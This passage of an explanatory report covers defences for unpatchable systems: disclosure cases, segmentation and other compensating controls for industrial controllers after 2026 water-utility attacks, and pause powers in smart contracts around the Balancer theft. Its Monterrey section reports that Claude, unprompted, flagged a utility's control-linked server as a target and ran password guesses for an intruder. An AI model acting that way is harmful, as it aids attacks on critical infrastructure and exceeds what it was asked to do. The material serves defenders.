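NXP argued that publication would help criminals and that its customers needed much more time to replace their systems. The university cited academic freedom and the public's interest in knowing that the cards were weak. On 18 July the court refused to ban the paper. It gave great weight to freedom of expression, and reasoned that any damage to NXP would come from flaws in the chip it had sold, not from an article about them. The paper appeared in October, as planned.

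Courts don't always decide this way. In 2013 the High Court in London granted Volkswagen a temporary ban on publishing a paper about a chip that stops thieves from starting a car without its key. Two of the paper's three authors were at Radboud. It came out in 2015 with one sentence removed.

Several facts made publication easier to defend in the MIFARE case. Much of the secret was already public, so the Nijmegen researchers could not have kept it by staying silent. Customers had about seven months between the warning and the paper. They could add guards or checks at important doors and replace the cards over time. An attacker also had to get close to a card or a reader, which limited how quickly the harm could spread. NXP's objection still had some merit, because a transport operator can't replace millions of cards in seven months, and passengers had no say in the choice of chip.

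Some of this carries over to industrial controllers. Plant owners can protect a flawed controller if they know which controller models have the flaw, what an attacker could do and how to block access. They don't need the method of attack. CISA's 2021 notice about the Rockwell key followed this pattern, and about five years passed before the agency listed the flaw as one that attackers had used. Owners may get less time in future, because anyone with a capable AI model can learn where to search from a notice that names the product and the type of flaw.

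The case is a poor guide to immutable contracts. A thief can attack from anywhere, empty the contract in minutes and keep the money. The comparison is simpler than Rescorla's because an empty contract leaves nothing for a public wave of attacks to take. A public warning reduces the expected loss only if the share of the money stolen during the rush to withdraw is smaller than the chance that a thief would have found the flaw anyway. That share could be large because depositors who don't follow the news will be slow to withdraw. Some finders therefore tell nobody and try to move the money to safety themselves.

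## Shielding industrial controllers and embedded devices from outside

The owner of a flawed industrial controller usually also owns the network around it, and can often protect the controller from there. A compensating control is a protection that an owner puts around a system because its flaw remains. It can be as simple as a locked cabinet or as elaborate as a firewall that inspects every message sent to the device.

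Much of the current advice depends on the premise that industrial traffic is predictable enough to filter. Lee (2026) makes this case in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*. An office computer may contact thousands of other machines in a week, while a pump controller may exchange messages with the same two or three for years. A filter can allow traffic from those machines and block the rest. Lee works for Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells the kind of firewall the article recommends.

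### Inventory

A plant would normally begin by listing every controller it owns, the firmware version on each, and everything that can connect to it, because it cannot shield a device it has forgotten. Lee notes that old systems are easy to recognise from their network traffic. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies also advise owners to check each controller's firmware against a trusted copy and to list every computer that can program a controller.

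On 30 July, CISA (2026) warned water utilities that attackers were targeting cellular modems installed by operators, vendors or contractors. These modems may be missing from inventories and other records, and routine scans may not find them. CISA included utilities with mature security in the warning. A small utility may learn more by asking each contractor what they installed and checking which SIM cards it pays for than by running another scan.

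### Taking controllers off the internet

Anyone in the world can try to send commands to a controller with a public internet address. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), advisory AA26-097A, describes how one group has used such access since at least March 2026. Seven US agencies published the advisory in April and expanded it in July.

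The attackers rented servers and used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to exposed controllers made by Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens. They copied the project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, then altered or deleted parts of the programs and changed the readings on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone noticing. At one victim, the altered program still ran the downstream equipment but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money.

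The agencies point out that the advisory concerns exposed and misconfigured controllers, not a new flaw. A patch would not have fixed those problems. Their first recommendation is to disconnect controllers from the public internet and send all remote access through a gateway, a separate computer that checks who is connecting and relays the traffic. The gateway can require a second proof of identity even if the controller behind it cannot.

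A gateway placed in front of a device that cannot be patched takes over its exposure to attack, which helps only if someone keeps the gateway patched. Attackers look for flaws in gateways too, and those flaws also become easier to find as attack capability improves. Modems can have the same problem, and in one reported case attackers installed remote-access software on a victim's modems. Phone carriers can provide a private network that keeps a plant's modems off the public internet.

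Disconnecting a controller protects it better than setting a password. After attackers locked operators out of Rockwell controllers in July 2026, Rockwell Automation clarified that a password is not enough by itself and is not the main defence.

Some contractors monitor plants over the internet and may not know about the attacks, so they can put a disconnected controller back online without meaning any harm. Contractors can also repeat one mistake at many sites. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency suggest in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that similar network set-ups, supplied by the same outside firms, may have let attackers repeat a successful attack at one utility after another.

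### Segmentation and allow-lists

Disconnecting a controller from the internet doesn't protect it from a computer inside the building. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, an attacker may take over the employee's computer. On a flat network, where every machine can contact every other, the attacker can then connect directly to the controller.

Segmentation divides the network so that only the machines that need a device can reach it. IEC 62443, an international series of industrial security standards, describes such a network in terms of zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, such as the controllers that treat a town's water. A conduit is a path between zones, where the owner decides what traffic to allow. In NIST's guide to operational technology security, Stouffer and colleagues recommend a similar layout, with a buffer network between the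 office and the plant so that machines on the two sides never connect directly.

A firewall or network switch enforces the layout with an allow-list of permitted connections, such as the one between the operator's computer and the pump controller, and drops all other traffic. Some controllers can hold an allow-list themselves.

This approach still works well when flaws become easier to find, because the list doesn't depend on what is wrong with the controller. The firewall blocks attacks from any machine that isn't on the list, even if the attacker is using an unreported flaw.

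An allow-list requires the owner to keep a complete and current record of legitimate connections. If the list omits a laptop that engineers use twice a year, they may find out in the middle of a repair. Staff may respond by writing broader rules, and after a few years the list may permit almost everything. An allow-list also fails if the attacker takes over a machine on it.

### Virtual patching

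Virtual patching means blocking traffic that would exploit a known flaw before it reaches the flawed device. The owner puts a firewall directly in front of the controller. An intrusion prevention system in the firewall compares the contents of each message with signatures, which are descriptions of hostile traffic.

A good signature describes the condition that triggers the flaw, such as a message longer than the controller can store, so it also catches exploits that look different from the first one. Narrow signatures, which match a single exploit and miss its variants, are less effective than they used to be because a model can produce variants of a working exploit in minutes, as one did in Forescout's experiment.

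Virtual patching relies on signatures, which require someone to know about the flaw first. It therefore suits published flaws that a manufacturer will not fix. It does little against a flaw that an attacker finds first, and AI search makes such discoveries more likely. Firewall companies probably also prioritize products that many of their customers own, so the owner of a rare old controller may never get the signatures they need.

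Some known flaws are also hard to describe in a signature. The Rockwell Logix key flaw is one example, because traffic sent with that key probably looks much like an engineer's. Attackers affiliated with Iran have exploited the flaw, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*.

A firewall can inspect commands only if it can parse the industrial protocol and decrypt any encrypted messages. Many old protocols have no encryption, which makes them easier to inspect. Blocking a legitimate command by mistake can stop a pump, as an attack might. Cautious operators may therefore set the firewall to raise alarms without blocking anything.

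If a plant doesn't use a protocol, blocking all of it is simpler than filtering it with signatures. For example, the owner of a MicroLogix 1400 who doesn't use Modbus TCP can block it at the firewall.

### One-way gateways and air gaps

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, the plant side has a light transmitter and the office side has only a receiver, so no signal can return. Managers can see tank levels and production figures, but an attacker who controls every computer in the office cannot send a command through the gateway. The joint NSA advisory recommends one-way gateways, where appropriate, for the historian, a database that stores a plant's measurements.

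Like an allow-list, a one-way gateway works against unreported flaws. It also has no rules that staff could gradually loosen. But it only suits connections where nothing has to travel inwards. If a contractor needs to adjust a program remotely, the plant has to provide another path, which attackers can try instead.

An air gap completely separates a system from other networks. Lee considers it achievable in theory but difficult in practice, because staff and contractors often breach it when they want a shortcut. Someone sets up a temporary link to transfer data, or a wireless connection for a quick repair, and then leaves it in place. People also find ways around data diodes when the rules get in the way of their work. Lee still considers both air gaps and diodes reasonable if the owner keeps checking for breaches.

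Isolation has drawbacks even when everyone respects it. Thrive, an IT services company, summarises guidance from CI Fortify, a CISA programme for critical infrastructure. According to the summary, physical isolation gives vital systems the best protection, but they fall behind on patches, monitoring gets worse and staff use more removable drives. Falling behind on patches hardly matters for a controller that will never get another one. Removable drives matter more because they can carry malware into a system that has no network connection.

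### Manual operation and recovery

If an attacker gets through, staff may still be able to run the plant by hand. After the attacks of July 2026, several utilities shut down the control computers and sent people out to operate the equipment, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*.

Attacks on water systems in two Minnesota cities did little harm. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the attackers took several controllers offline in Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, but crews kept the water system running. In Braham, a city of about 1,700, residents drew on the water tower while public works staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

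Other utilities did worse. By 30 July, the FBI had received reports from at least seven states, some describing flooding or a loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA reports that some utilities had to tell residents to boil their water or had to run equipment by hand for long periods. The FBI found that the harm depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

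Manual operation requires hand controls, enough trained people and a process slow enough for them to manage. A full water tower gives a town hours to respond, while some chemical processes may leave operators only seconds. Staff also need some gauges that do not depend on the network, because the attackers in the April advisory altered what operators saw on their screens.

Recovery depends heavily on backups. Rockwell's procedure for regaining access to a locked controller erases its program, so an owner with no offline copy would have to rebuild it. The FBI warns that a backup may contain the attackers' changes, so staff should check it before restoring it.

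### How predictable industrial traffic is

Lee's premise is much better supported for who contacts a controller than for what they send.

Forescout's 2022 study OT:ICEFALL is the main reason to doubt that signatures can catch malicious messages. It described 56 flaws in products from ten makers of industrial equipment. Many of the flaws came from design decisions, such as accepting commands without checking who sent them. On such a controller, an attacker who wants to stop a pump can send the same command an operator would, so a signature has no malicious pattern to match.

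NSA advisory AA26-231A, published in August 2026, describes attackers using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers that were exposed to the internet or poorly protected. The scripts relied on open-source industrial software and looked like legitimate monitoring tools. They could read and change a controller's memory, settings and program through Siemens' normal protocol. The agencies judged that AI had greatly reduced the skill and time needed to write working attack scripts for industrial systems, and that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. They warned of possible damage but reported no disruption from this campaign.

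A defender can still judge such messages by their context. The agencies advise owners to look for connections from machines that engineers don't use, changes outside scheduled maintenance, activity at odd hours and traffic from unexpected countries. The attackers in the April advisory also used genuine programming software, but they ran it on rented servers that an American water plant would not need to communicate with. A strict allow-list would have blocked those connections without examining the messages.

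Context helps much less if the attacker controls the operator's own computer, because the commands then come from the expected machine and may arrive at a normal time. Some controllers have a physical mode switch that can still block changes to the program. The FBI advises owners to keep it in the "run" position except during updates, and to check the program before turning it to "run", because the switch also protects any changes an attacker has already made. The switch generally doesn't block ordinary operating commands, since the operator needs to send them. A firewall that can read the protocol could block dangerous values, such as an excessive target pressure, but someone would first have to work out the safe range for each setting.

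A strict filter on unusual messages could also block unusual commands that operators may need to send in an emergency. A sensible compromise is to block unknown machines but only raise an alarm when a known machine sends an unusual message.

A plant also has to record its normal traffic while no attacker is present, or the filter will accept the attacker's connections too. The FBI traced the group's use of some internet addresses back to January 2025, about 15 months before it published the first version of its advisory, so traffic recorded in that period could include the group's connections.

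### The Monterrey intrusion

In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, a barrier held even though the attacker was already inside. The unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, making heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security recovered a large amount of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to study the part about the utility.

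Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an attacker got into a utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude map it. Although the attacker had not asked for industrial systems, Claude picked out a server that linked the office network to the plant's control equipment and recommended it as a target. The server's web page required a single password. Claude compiled likely passwords from the manufacturer's documentation and information about the utility, then ran two rounds of automated guesses.

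All the guesses failed. The attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence of access to any control system, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

As far as the evidence shows, the attacker failed because the password wasn't on the list. Segmentation did less than it should have, because a compromised office machine could reach the login page. A strict allow-list would have let only a few named computers open that page, so the attacker would have needed to take over one of them first. The attacker also wasn't originally interested in industrial systems, and someone determined to disrupt the water supply might have kept trying.

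Dragos concludes that prevention alone will become less effective and that plants also need to monitor their networks and respond quickly. Dragos sells monitoring products, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the case supports it. A large burst of failed logins is easy to notice if someone is watching, and noticing it would have given the utility time to act before any guess succeeded.

Dragos also found that the AI models contributed no new techniques against industrial equipment. They made known techniques faster to use and drew attention to a system the attacker might otherwise have overlooked. Many old controllers have had some protection because ordinary criminals didn't recognise them, and this kind of AI help weakens it.

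### Evidence on how well the controls work

Published support for these controls comes mostly from incident reports, engineering reasoning and the judgement of people who respond to break-ins. Neither Lee nor the agencies say how often segmentation or virtual patching stops attacks.

The nearest thing to a comparison of flat and well-structured networks is a commentary by SANS, a security training organisation, on Dragos's 2026 annual report. It says that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in flat networks, while the same kinds of intrusion were slower and easier to notice and manage in well-structured ones. SANS attributes the difference to structure rather than tools or staffing. That is plausible, but SANS gives no figures, and organisations that divide their networks carefully probably do other things well too.

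Incident reports also leave out most successes. When a firewall blocks a connection from an unknown source, the only record may be an unpublished log entry. The agencies describe the plants that attackers entered, but there is no matching account of similar plants that kept them out.

The case for disconnecting controllers is still strong, because the attacks that the FBI describes could not have started without a connection to an internet-facing device. The National Audit Office drew a similar lesson about firewalls from WannaCry.

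Virtual patching has the weakest support in the 2026 record. The July attackers probably used no software flaw, so there was nothing for a signature to block. A useful test would send known exploits, new variants of them and a month of a plant's normal traffic through the same firewall, then count the attacks it missed and the legitimate commands it blocked.

### A small water utility with a twenty-year-old controller

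A hypothetical town of 2,000 people has one well, a small treatment building and a water tower. A twenty-year-old PLC starts the well pump when the tower runs low and stops it when the tower is full. The manufacturer no longer updates its firmware, and the controller accepts commands without a password. A contractor once fitted a cellular modem to provide remote help. The operator's computer shares a network with the town hall.

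The town should unplug the modem on the first day, because that removes an attacker's easiest way in at almost no cost. The operator then saves a copy of the controller's program, compares it with the last version the town trusts, and stores the copy offline. Once the program passes this check, the operator turns the controller's mode switch to "run".

Next, the town asks the contractor what else is connected and learns of a second modem at the tower. The contractor still needs occasional access, so the town sets up a gateway that requires a second proof of identity, and the operator turns it on only when the contractor calls.

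The town then puts a small firewall between the town hall and the water plant. Its allow-list lets the operator's computer contact the controller, the tower's level sensor report to the controller, and the contractor connect through the gateway during an agreed visit. The operator's computer should no longer handle email or web browsing, because it is now the most valuable machine for an attacker to take over.

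The town can probably do without a one-way gateway, because the town hall needs pump figures only once a month and the operator can write them down. Virtual patching is also a low priority. With so few permitted connections, it would help mainly if an attacker took over the operator's computer, and the town has nobody to keep the signatures current.

Preparing for manual operation deserves more effort. Suppose the tower holds 500 cubic metres and the town uses 600 a day. If the pump stops, a full tower lasts 20 hours and a half-full one ten, less whatever the town must keep for fighting fires. The operator needs a hand switch at the pump and a gauge on the tower that works without the controller. A float switch wired directly to the pump can prevent an overflow even if an attacker orders the pump to keep running. The operator should practise the whole procedure regularly.

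These measures leave some risks in place:

| Where the attack starts | What stands in the way | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger scanning the internet | The controller has no public address | Someone installs another modem |
| An infected computer in the town hall | The firewall refuses the connection | The firewall has an unpatched flaw or a careless rule |
| The contractor's stolen login | The second proof of identity, and a gateway that is usually off | The attacker gets in during a visit |
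| The operator's computer | The mode switch blocks changes to the program | The attacker stops the pump, and staff must run it by hand |
| Someone inside the pump house | A lock | Almost anything |

The main obstacles are money and skill, both of which local water plants often lack, as Stengle and Tucker note. CISA scans critical infrastructure organisations' internet-facing systems for free, and the Environmental Protection Agency offers water utilities technical help, but neither agency can find a modem that nobody has told it about.

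The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency advise owners to replace or isolate equipment that no longer gets updates. If replacement has to wait, they advise pairing compensating controls with a firm date for retiring the device. The town should set that date now, because a council has little reason to pay to replace a controller that has worked for twenty years.

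## Pausing a smart contract

A public smart contract has no private network around it to block attacks, so its developers have to build any barrier into the code. The simplest barrier is a pause switch, which makes some or all of the contract's functions reject every call until someone turns them back on.

A pause does not change the code, so the flaw is still there when the contract reopens, whereas an upgrade replaces the code. An account freeze stops only one address from moving its funds, and a network halt stops every contract on a blockchain.

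*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies pauses and similar measures by how much they stop and who can order them. Narrower measures affect fewer uninvolved users but can be easier to evade. In November 2025 the company behind the Sonic blockchain froze suspected thieves' addresses within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds still got out through an address it had not frozen.

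### How a pause works

A pausable function first checks a stored setting and stops if the setting is on. Designers choose which functions make the check. Maple's *Emergency Pause*, part of a lending service's documentation, describes one switch for the whole system and one for each contract, such as a single loan. It also describes a way to exempt a specific function so staff can use it during the recovery. A pause also has to cover every route to the flaw. *Axient* (2026), a design for a trading system, warns that pausing one component isn't enough if the same risky action remains available through another.

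A person or group who can pause a contract is often called a guardian. At Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, any three members of a seven-person guardian group can act together, according to Balancer's *Emergency subDAO*. Liqwid, a lending service, gave its core team a switch that needs only one signature and can halt its markets within 5 to 15 minutes if a price feed fails. Some projects let all their token holders vote on emergency measures, but Elem and Talmon found that this takes days or weeks.

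An automatic monitor can also trigger a pause. In January 2025, Hypernative (2025), a security company, asked Balancer's voters to let its system pause certain pools without waiting for the signers. The system looks for thefts in progress and for newly deployed contracts that appear to target Balancer. Its key can only pause pools.

Designers also decide whether users can withdraw during a pause. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* explains that a pause stops trading and new deposits but users can always take their money out. They receive a proportional share of each token in the paused pool, which is simpler than a trade because the contract doesn't have to work out a price. However, if the flaw is in the withdrawal function itself, thieves can still exploit it during the pause, so a designer can't guarantee both that users can always withdraw and that a pause will stop every theft.

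Balancer's contracts have separate permissions for pausing and unpausing. In V3, the exchange's newest version, anyone can switch a paused pool into "recovery mode", which lets users withdraw their proportional share, according to Balancer's *Pool Role Permissions*. Depositors can then leave without waiting for the guardian.

### Why designers let the power expire

Many contracts have a pause window, a limited period after deployment during which a guardian can halt them. The period is limited because depositors have to trust the guardian not to misuse this power or lose control of it, even if the guardian never uses it. If the code ends the power on a fixed date, depositors don't need to trust anyone to give it up.

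Balancer V2 launched in 2021 with a three-month window for pausing its vault, the contract that holds the tokens of every pool. Balancer promised in its documentation that after those three months the vault would be "unstoppable", even by Balancer. A short window makes sense if people usually find serious flaws soon after launch.

The pools had a six-month pause window, which started when Balancer deployed the factory, the contract that creates pools. A pool created in the fifth month therefore had about a month of protection. People could still create pools after the sixth month, but nobody could ever pause them.

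Balancer changed its approach after a theft in 2023. A 2024 proposal to its voters, *Payload PR*, argued that Balancer could have prevented all the losses if it had been able to pause every affected pool. The proposal introduced a new type of pool that the guardian can pause during a four-year window ending in February 2028. A pause still in force when the window ends can last through a 180-day buffer, after which the pool reopens permanently. Without the buffer, a flaw found on the last day of the window would leave almost no time to respond.

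### The Balancer theft of November 2025

On 3 November 2025, thieves exploited a rounding error in Balancer V2's Composable Stable Pools, which hold tokens of roughly equal value, to withdraw more than they were entitled to. Versions 5 and 6 of these pools had the flaw, but only version 6 was still within its pause window.

| | Version 5 pools | Version 6 pools |
|---|---|---|
| Factory deployed | July 2023 | February 2024 |
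| Pause window | Six months, closed about January 2024 | Four years, open until February 2028 |
| Response to the theft | Nobody could pause them | Paused about 20 minutes after the first alert |
| Result | Bore most of the losses | $19.3 million protected |

Rekt's *Balancer* reports that Hypernative's emergency controls had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that a minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause was paused. Large depositors, including Crypto.com and Ether.fi, then withdrew their money safely.

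Balancer's post-mortem put the amount stolen at $121.1 million and the amount recovered or protected at $45.7 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. The $45.7 million includes the $19.3 million in the paused pools, which thieves never took. White-hat rescues and a partner project returned the other $26.4 million, leaving the thieves with about $94.7 million. This is consistent with the $94.8 million that Elem and Talmon cite from the same post-mortem. AMBCrypto subtracts the whole $45.7 million and so understates what the thieves kept.

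Outside estimates of the theft were higher. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported an estimate of about $128 million from the security company Cyvers on the day of the theft. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) put the total at more than $125 million, but included losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code. Bankless counted $3.4 million taken from one such copy and roughly $12 million at risk in another on the Berachain network, whose validators halted the chain. Differences in which copies were counted probably explain part of the gap.

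The case is close to a natural experiment, because the two groups of pools had the same flaw and the same operator, and faced the same attack on the same day. But the thieves chose which pools to attack and in what order. If they started with version 5 because those pools held more money, or because they knew that nobody could pause them, some version 6 pools might have survived without a pause.

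Some pools without a working pause kept their money. Balancer and the security company Certora later moved about $4.1 million out of older vulnerable pools that no thief had emptied, according to Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*. The $19.3 million is therefore the most the pause could have saved in version 6. Version 6 may also have lost some money before the pause, since ForkLog reports only that its pools "avoided extensive depletion".

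It is also unclear how much a longer window would have saved in version 5. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that the thieves took the money in under 30 minutes. If they took most of it in the first 20, a pause at the same moment would have come too late for the largest pools.

### Whether flaws outlast the window

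The Balancer theft is the obvious example to cite in favor of a pause power that never expires. The argument holds only if flaws surface long after deployment, defenders have time to react, and the power harms users less than the thefts it prevents would.

The first of these claims is well supported. The window on version 5 had closed about 22 months before the theft. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) also reports that the company reviewed Balancer V2 three times in 2021 and found several rounding problems similar to the one the thieves exploited, although the code in its first review didn't yet contain that error.

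A short pause window covers little of the risk if flaws don't surface early. Suppose someone finds a given flaw at a steady rate of 0.1 a year. The chance of discovery is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%, within six months and 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%, within four years. A jump in attack capability makes a short window even less useful, because discoveries then cluster after the jump, when many old windows have already closed. CertiK's count of thefts from contracts at least a year old rose sharply in the first half of 2026, which fits this pattern.

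This supports a longer window more clearly than a permanent one. A four-year window would have covered the 2025 theft. But an immutable contract can hold money for as long as its blockchain runs, and no fixed window covers that whole period.

### Whether defenders have time to react

Blockchains process a transaction completely or not at all, so a guardian cannot interrupt a theft carried out in a single transaction. A pause helps only when there is some warning, or when something is left to protect after the first theft.

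Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, studied 181 incidents in decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts) that took place on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022. In 103 of the attacks, or 56%, the attacker put a contract on the chain in one transaction and began the theft in a later one. Defenders could in principle have read the hostile contract in between and worked out its purpose. For attacks on flaws in a service's financial design, the gap averaged about an hour but varied widely.

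Few defenders were fast enough to use it. Of 183 victims, 87 had a pause function, and 51 of those used it within 48 hours. Only one did so within the first hour, and another 24 within six hours. Zhou and colleagues' statistical model of the losses gave no strong evidence that having an audit and a pause function reduced the harm, but faster and more open responses were associated with smaller losses. They warn that the sample was small.

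The 56% may also shrink as defences improve. Zhou and colleagues suggest that attackers left a gap partly because no tool could yet analyse a hostile contract in time. If monitors start catching hostile contracts, attackers have a reason to stop leaving the gap.

Elem and Talmon's newer study covers 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency measure could have applied in 601 of them, and found that somebody used one in 130. For 52 well-documented cases they compared who had ordered the measure:

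| Who could act | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small set of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council with limited emergency powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or network-wide decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The five cases in the last row were mostly recoveries, in which someone had often frozen the money before the vote, so the row is misleading as a measure of speed or skill. Councils did better than key holders despite being slower, but nine cases are too few to show that councils are the better choice.

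Response times seem to have improved since 2022, though the two studies measured them differently. Zhou and colleagues measured from the start of the incident, while Elem and Talmon measured from the first credible alert, so if nobody noticed a theft for an hour, their response time is an hour shorter. *Legitimate Overrides*, a summary of the newer study, reports that the success rate of interventions rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025. With so few cases a year, a handful of large incidents could account for much of that rise.

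Single-transaction thefts are a weaker objection to pausing when a project has many contracts with the same flaw, because the guardian can still save the others after a thief empties one. In May 2025 thieves drained one market of Cork Protocol, a financial service, and its team paused the remaining markets within roughly an hour. A pause can do much less for a single large contract that a thief can empty in one transaction.

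### What a standing pause power costs

Elem and Talmon express the trade-off as a formula for the expected cost of an emergency power:

Expected cost = C + Σ p(h) × (T × D(h) + B)

Here C is the standing cost of letting someone hold the power, and p(h) is the probability of an attack of type h. T is the time it takes to contain the attack, D(h) is the money lost per unit of time, and B is the disruption the emergency measure itself causes. The sum runs over the types of attack the designer expects.

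Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contract holds $100 million and has a 5% chance each year of an attack that drains $1 million a minute. Without a pause, the expected loss is $5 million a year. If a guardian can stop the attack after 30 minutes, the expected loss falls to $1.5 million. The power to pause is therefore worth having if its other costs are below $3.5 million a year. If attacks become twice as likely, that limit doubles. This calculation assumes that losses build up steadily, so it overstates the benefit of pausing where thefts are instant. If the thief takes everything in one transaction, the pause saves nothing.

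The standing cost, C, is the hardest part to estimate. Elem and Talmon say it is better to treat it as an aid to thinking than as something a designer can measure. It includes the risk of abuse, which the Balancer proposal of 2024 acknowledged. Someone could have pressured the key holders or voters into pausing the pools and then removing everyone else's right to reopen them. Balancer's users could still have withdrawn their funds, but they would have lost the exchange.

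A pause that also blocks withdrawals is riskier for users, because the guardian can lock up their money for as long as it chooses. Pausing a lending contract can also hurt borrowers if it stops them from repaying or adding collateral. Prices keep moving during the pause, so some borrowers could lose their collateral when the contract reopens.

Guardians also have to act on uncertain information. In June 2023 Balancer's emergency group put all the Composable Stable Pools into recovery mode because of a report that Balancer's developers could not immediately confirm or rule out. Investigators came to believe that many of the pools could run safely without recovery mode, but the group lacked the power to switch them back and had to ask for a vote, according to Balancer's *[BIP-343] Grant emergencyDAO disable recovery mode on Weighted and ComposableStable pools*. The mistake did little harm because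 recovery mode stopped Balancer's fees but left trading open, whereas a full pause would have stopped trading too.

### Stolen keys

A thief who steals a guardian's key gets all of its powers. This is a serious objection to a general admin key, since Hacken attributed most of the value stolen in the second quarter of 2026 to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. The objection is much weaker for a key that can only pause the contract, because a thief with that key alone can stop the service, perhaps to demand a ransom, but cannot take the deposits.

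A pause can limit the damage even when other keys are stolen, if different people hold the power to pause. In October 2024 thieves used developers' compromised devices to take about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service. A council paused the service on three networks and contained the theft a little under two hours after it began. By that evening Radiant had removed the compromised signers.

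Balancer adjusted its emergency arrangements in late 2025. *[BIP-883] Emergency Safe Governance Improvements Q4 2025* proposed cutting the number of signers needed for emergency action from four of seven to three, because waiting for a fourth could waste valuable minutes. It also withdrew a permission that a thief with stolen keys could have used to permanently disable one function of the exchange. The proposal wrongly describes three of seven as a majority. The real safeguard is that the three signers must come from at least two organisations. A lower threshold is easier for thieves as well as defenders to reach, which is tolerable only because the group's powers are narrow.

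### Middle ways

Designers can keep some of the benefits of a pause with fewer of its risks. Pause-only keys have the best evidence of use, because Balancer's version 6 pools relied on one during the November 2025 theft. In January 2026 Hypernative asked for the same power over Balancer V3's pools and vault, citing its performance in that incident. Hypernative sells the monitoring service, so its account of that success is not neutral. The wider power would also make a false alarm more harmful, since mistakenly pausing the vault would affect every pool on a network.

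Some designs let the power to pause expire but make it renewable. Lido, a service through which people earn rewards for helping to secure Ethereum, uses a contract called GateSeal that lets a committee pause a fixed list of contracts for a fixed time. The committee's power ends on a set date, and nobody can change these terms afterwards. According to Lido's documentation, a decision under its newer voting rules may take longer than the pause lasts, so such a design also needs a way to extend the pause.

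Elem and Talmon suggest that a pause power should end only after the contract has passed security milestones, such as a mathematical proof of its code or a long bug bounty with no critical find. This would be better than ending the power on a date chosen in advance. But a contract that passed these milestones in 2024 has not been tested against the models of 2026, so it would need to pass them again after each large improvement in the tools.

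A selective pause stops only some functions. In the *Axient* design, the guardian blocks actions that increase a trader's risk but still allows those that reduce it. Elem and Talmon found that measures aimed at single accounts or features had a higher median containment success (25.8%) than measures covering a whole service or network (10.0%), and were slightly faster. Operators may choose narrow measures in easier incidents, so this difference doesn't prove that narrow measures work better.

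Withdrawal rate limits address instant theft more directly by capping how much money can leave the contract in a given period, whoever asks for it. If a contract holds $100 million and lets out at most 5% of that an hour, a thief can take only $5 million in the first hour, however few transactions the theft needs. That gives a guardian time to pause the contract. But honest depositors face the same cap. In a panic, they would need at least 20 hours to withdraw everything, and the thief could use up each hour's allowance before they got any of it.

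Evidence for rate limits mostly comes from simulation. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) describes a bridge, a system that moves assets between blockchains, whose withdrawal limits tighten automatically as messages between the chains slow down. In a replay of 547 days of past data, the worst shortfall was 73% smaller. A replay can't show how thieves would adapt to the limits. The paper notes that such automatic brakes remain rare in decentralised finance.

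Another approach blocks the harmful transaction before it takes effect. With the Phylax Credible Layer, developers write rules describing states that their contract should never reach. The computer that orders transactions for the network tests each one first and drops any that would break a rule. This can stop a theft that fits into a single transaction, without anyone noticing it. Elem and Talmon report that Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, adopted the system in January 2026, and that early users had each written between one and six rules. They don't report any theft that it has stopped. Developers also have to foresee what could go wrong, which is harder for a flaw that nobody knows about.

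## Upgradeability and its costs

Pausing a flawed contract stops it but doesn't repair it. It can be repaired only if someone is able to replace its code. Upgradeable contracts allow this while keeping the same address, data and money.

A developer has to choose a proxy design before deployment, so it can protect only systems whose designers expected to need it. Most of the robbed contracts that Huang and colleagues collected had no proxy.

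### How a proxy works

The usual design splits the program into two contracts. The proxy has a fixed address and holds the data and the money. The logic contract holds the working code. *Upgrading smart contracts* describes how the two cooperate:

1. A user calls a function at the proxy's address.
2. The proxy looks up the address of the current logic contract, which it keeps in its own storage.
3. The proxy runs the logic contract's code as if that code were its own, so the code reads and changes the proxy's data and can move the proxy's money.
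4. The result goes back to the user, who need not know that a second contract exists.

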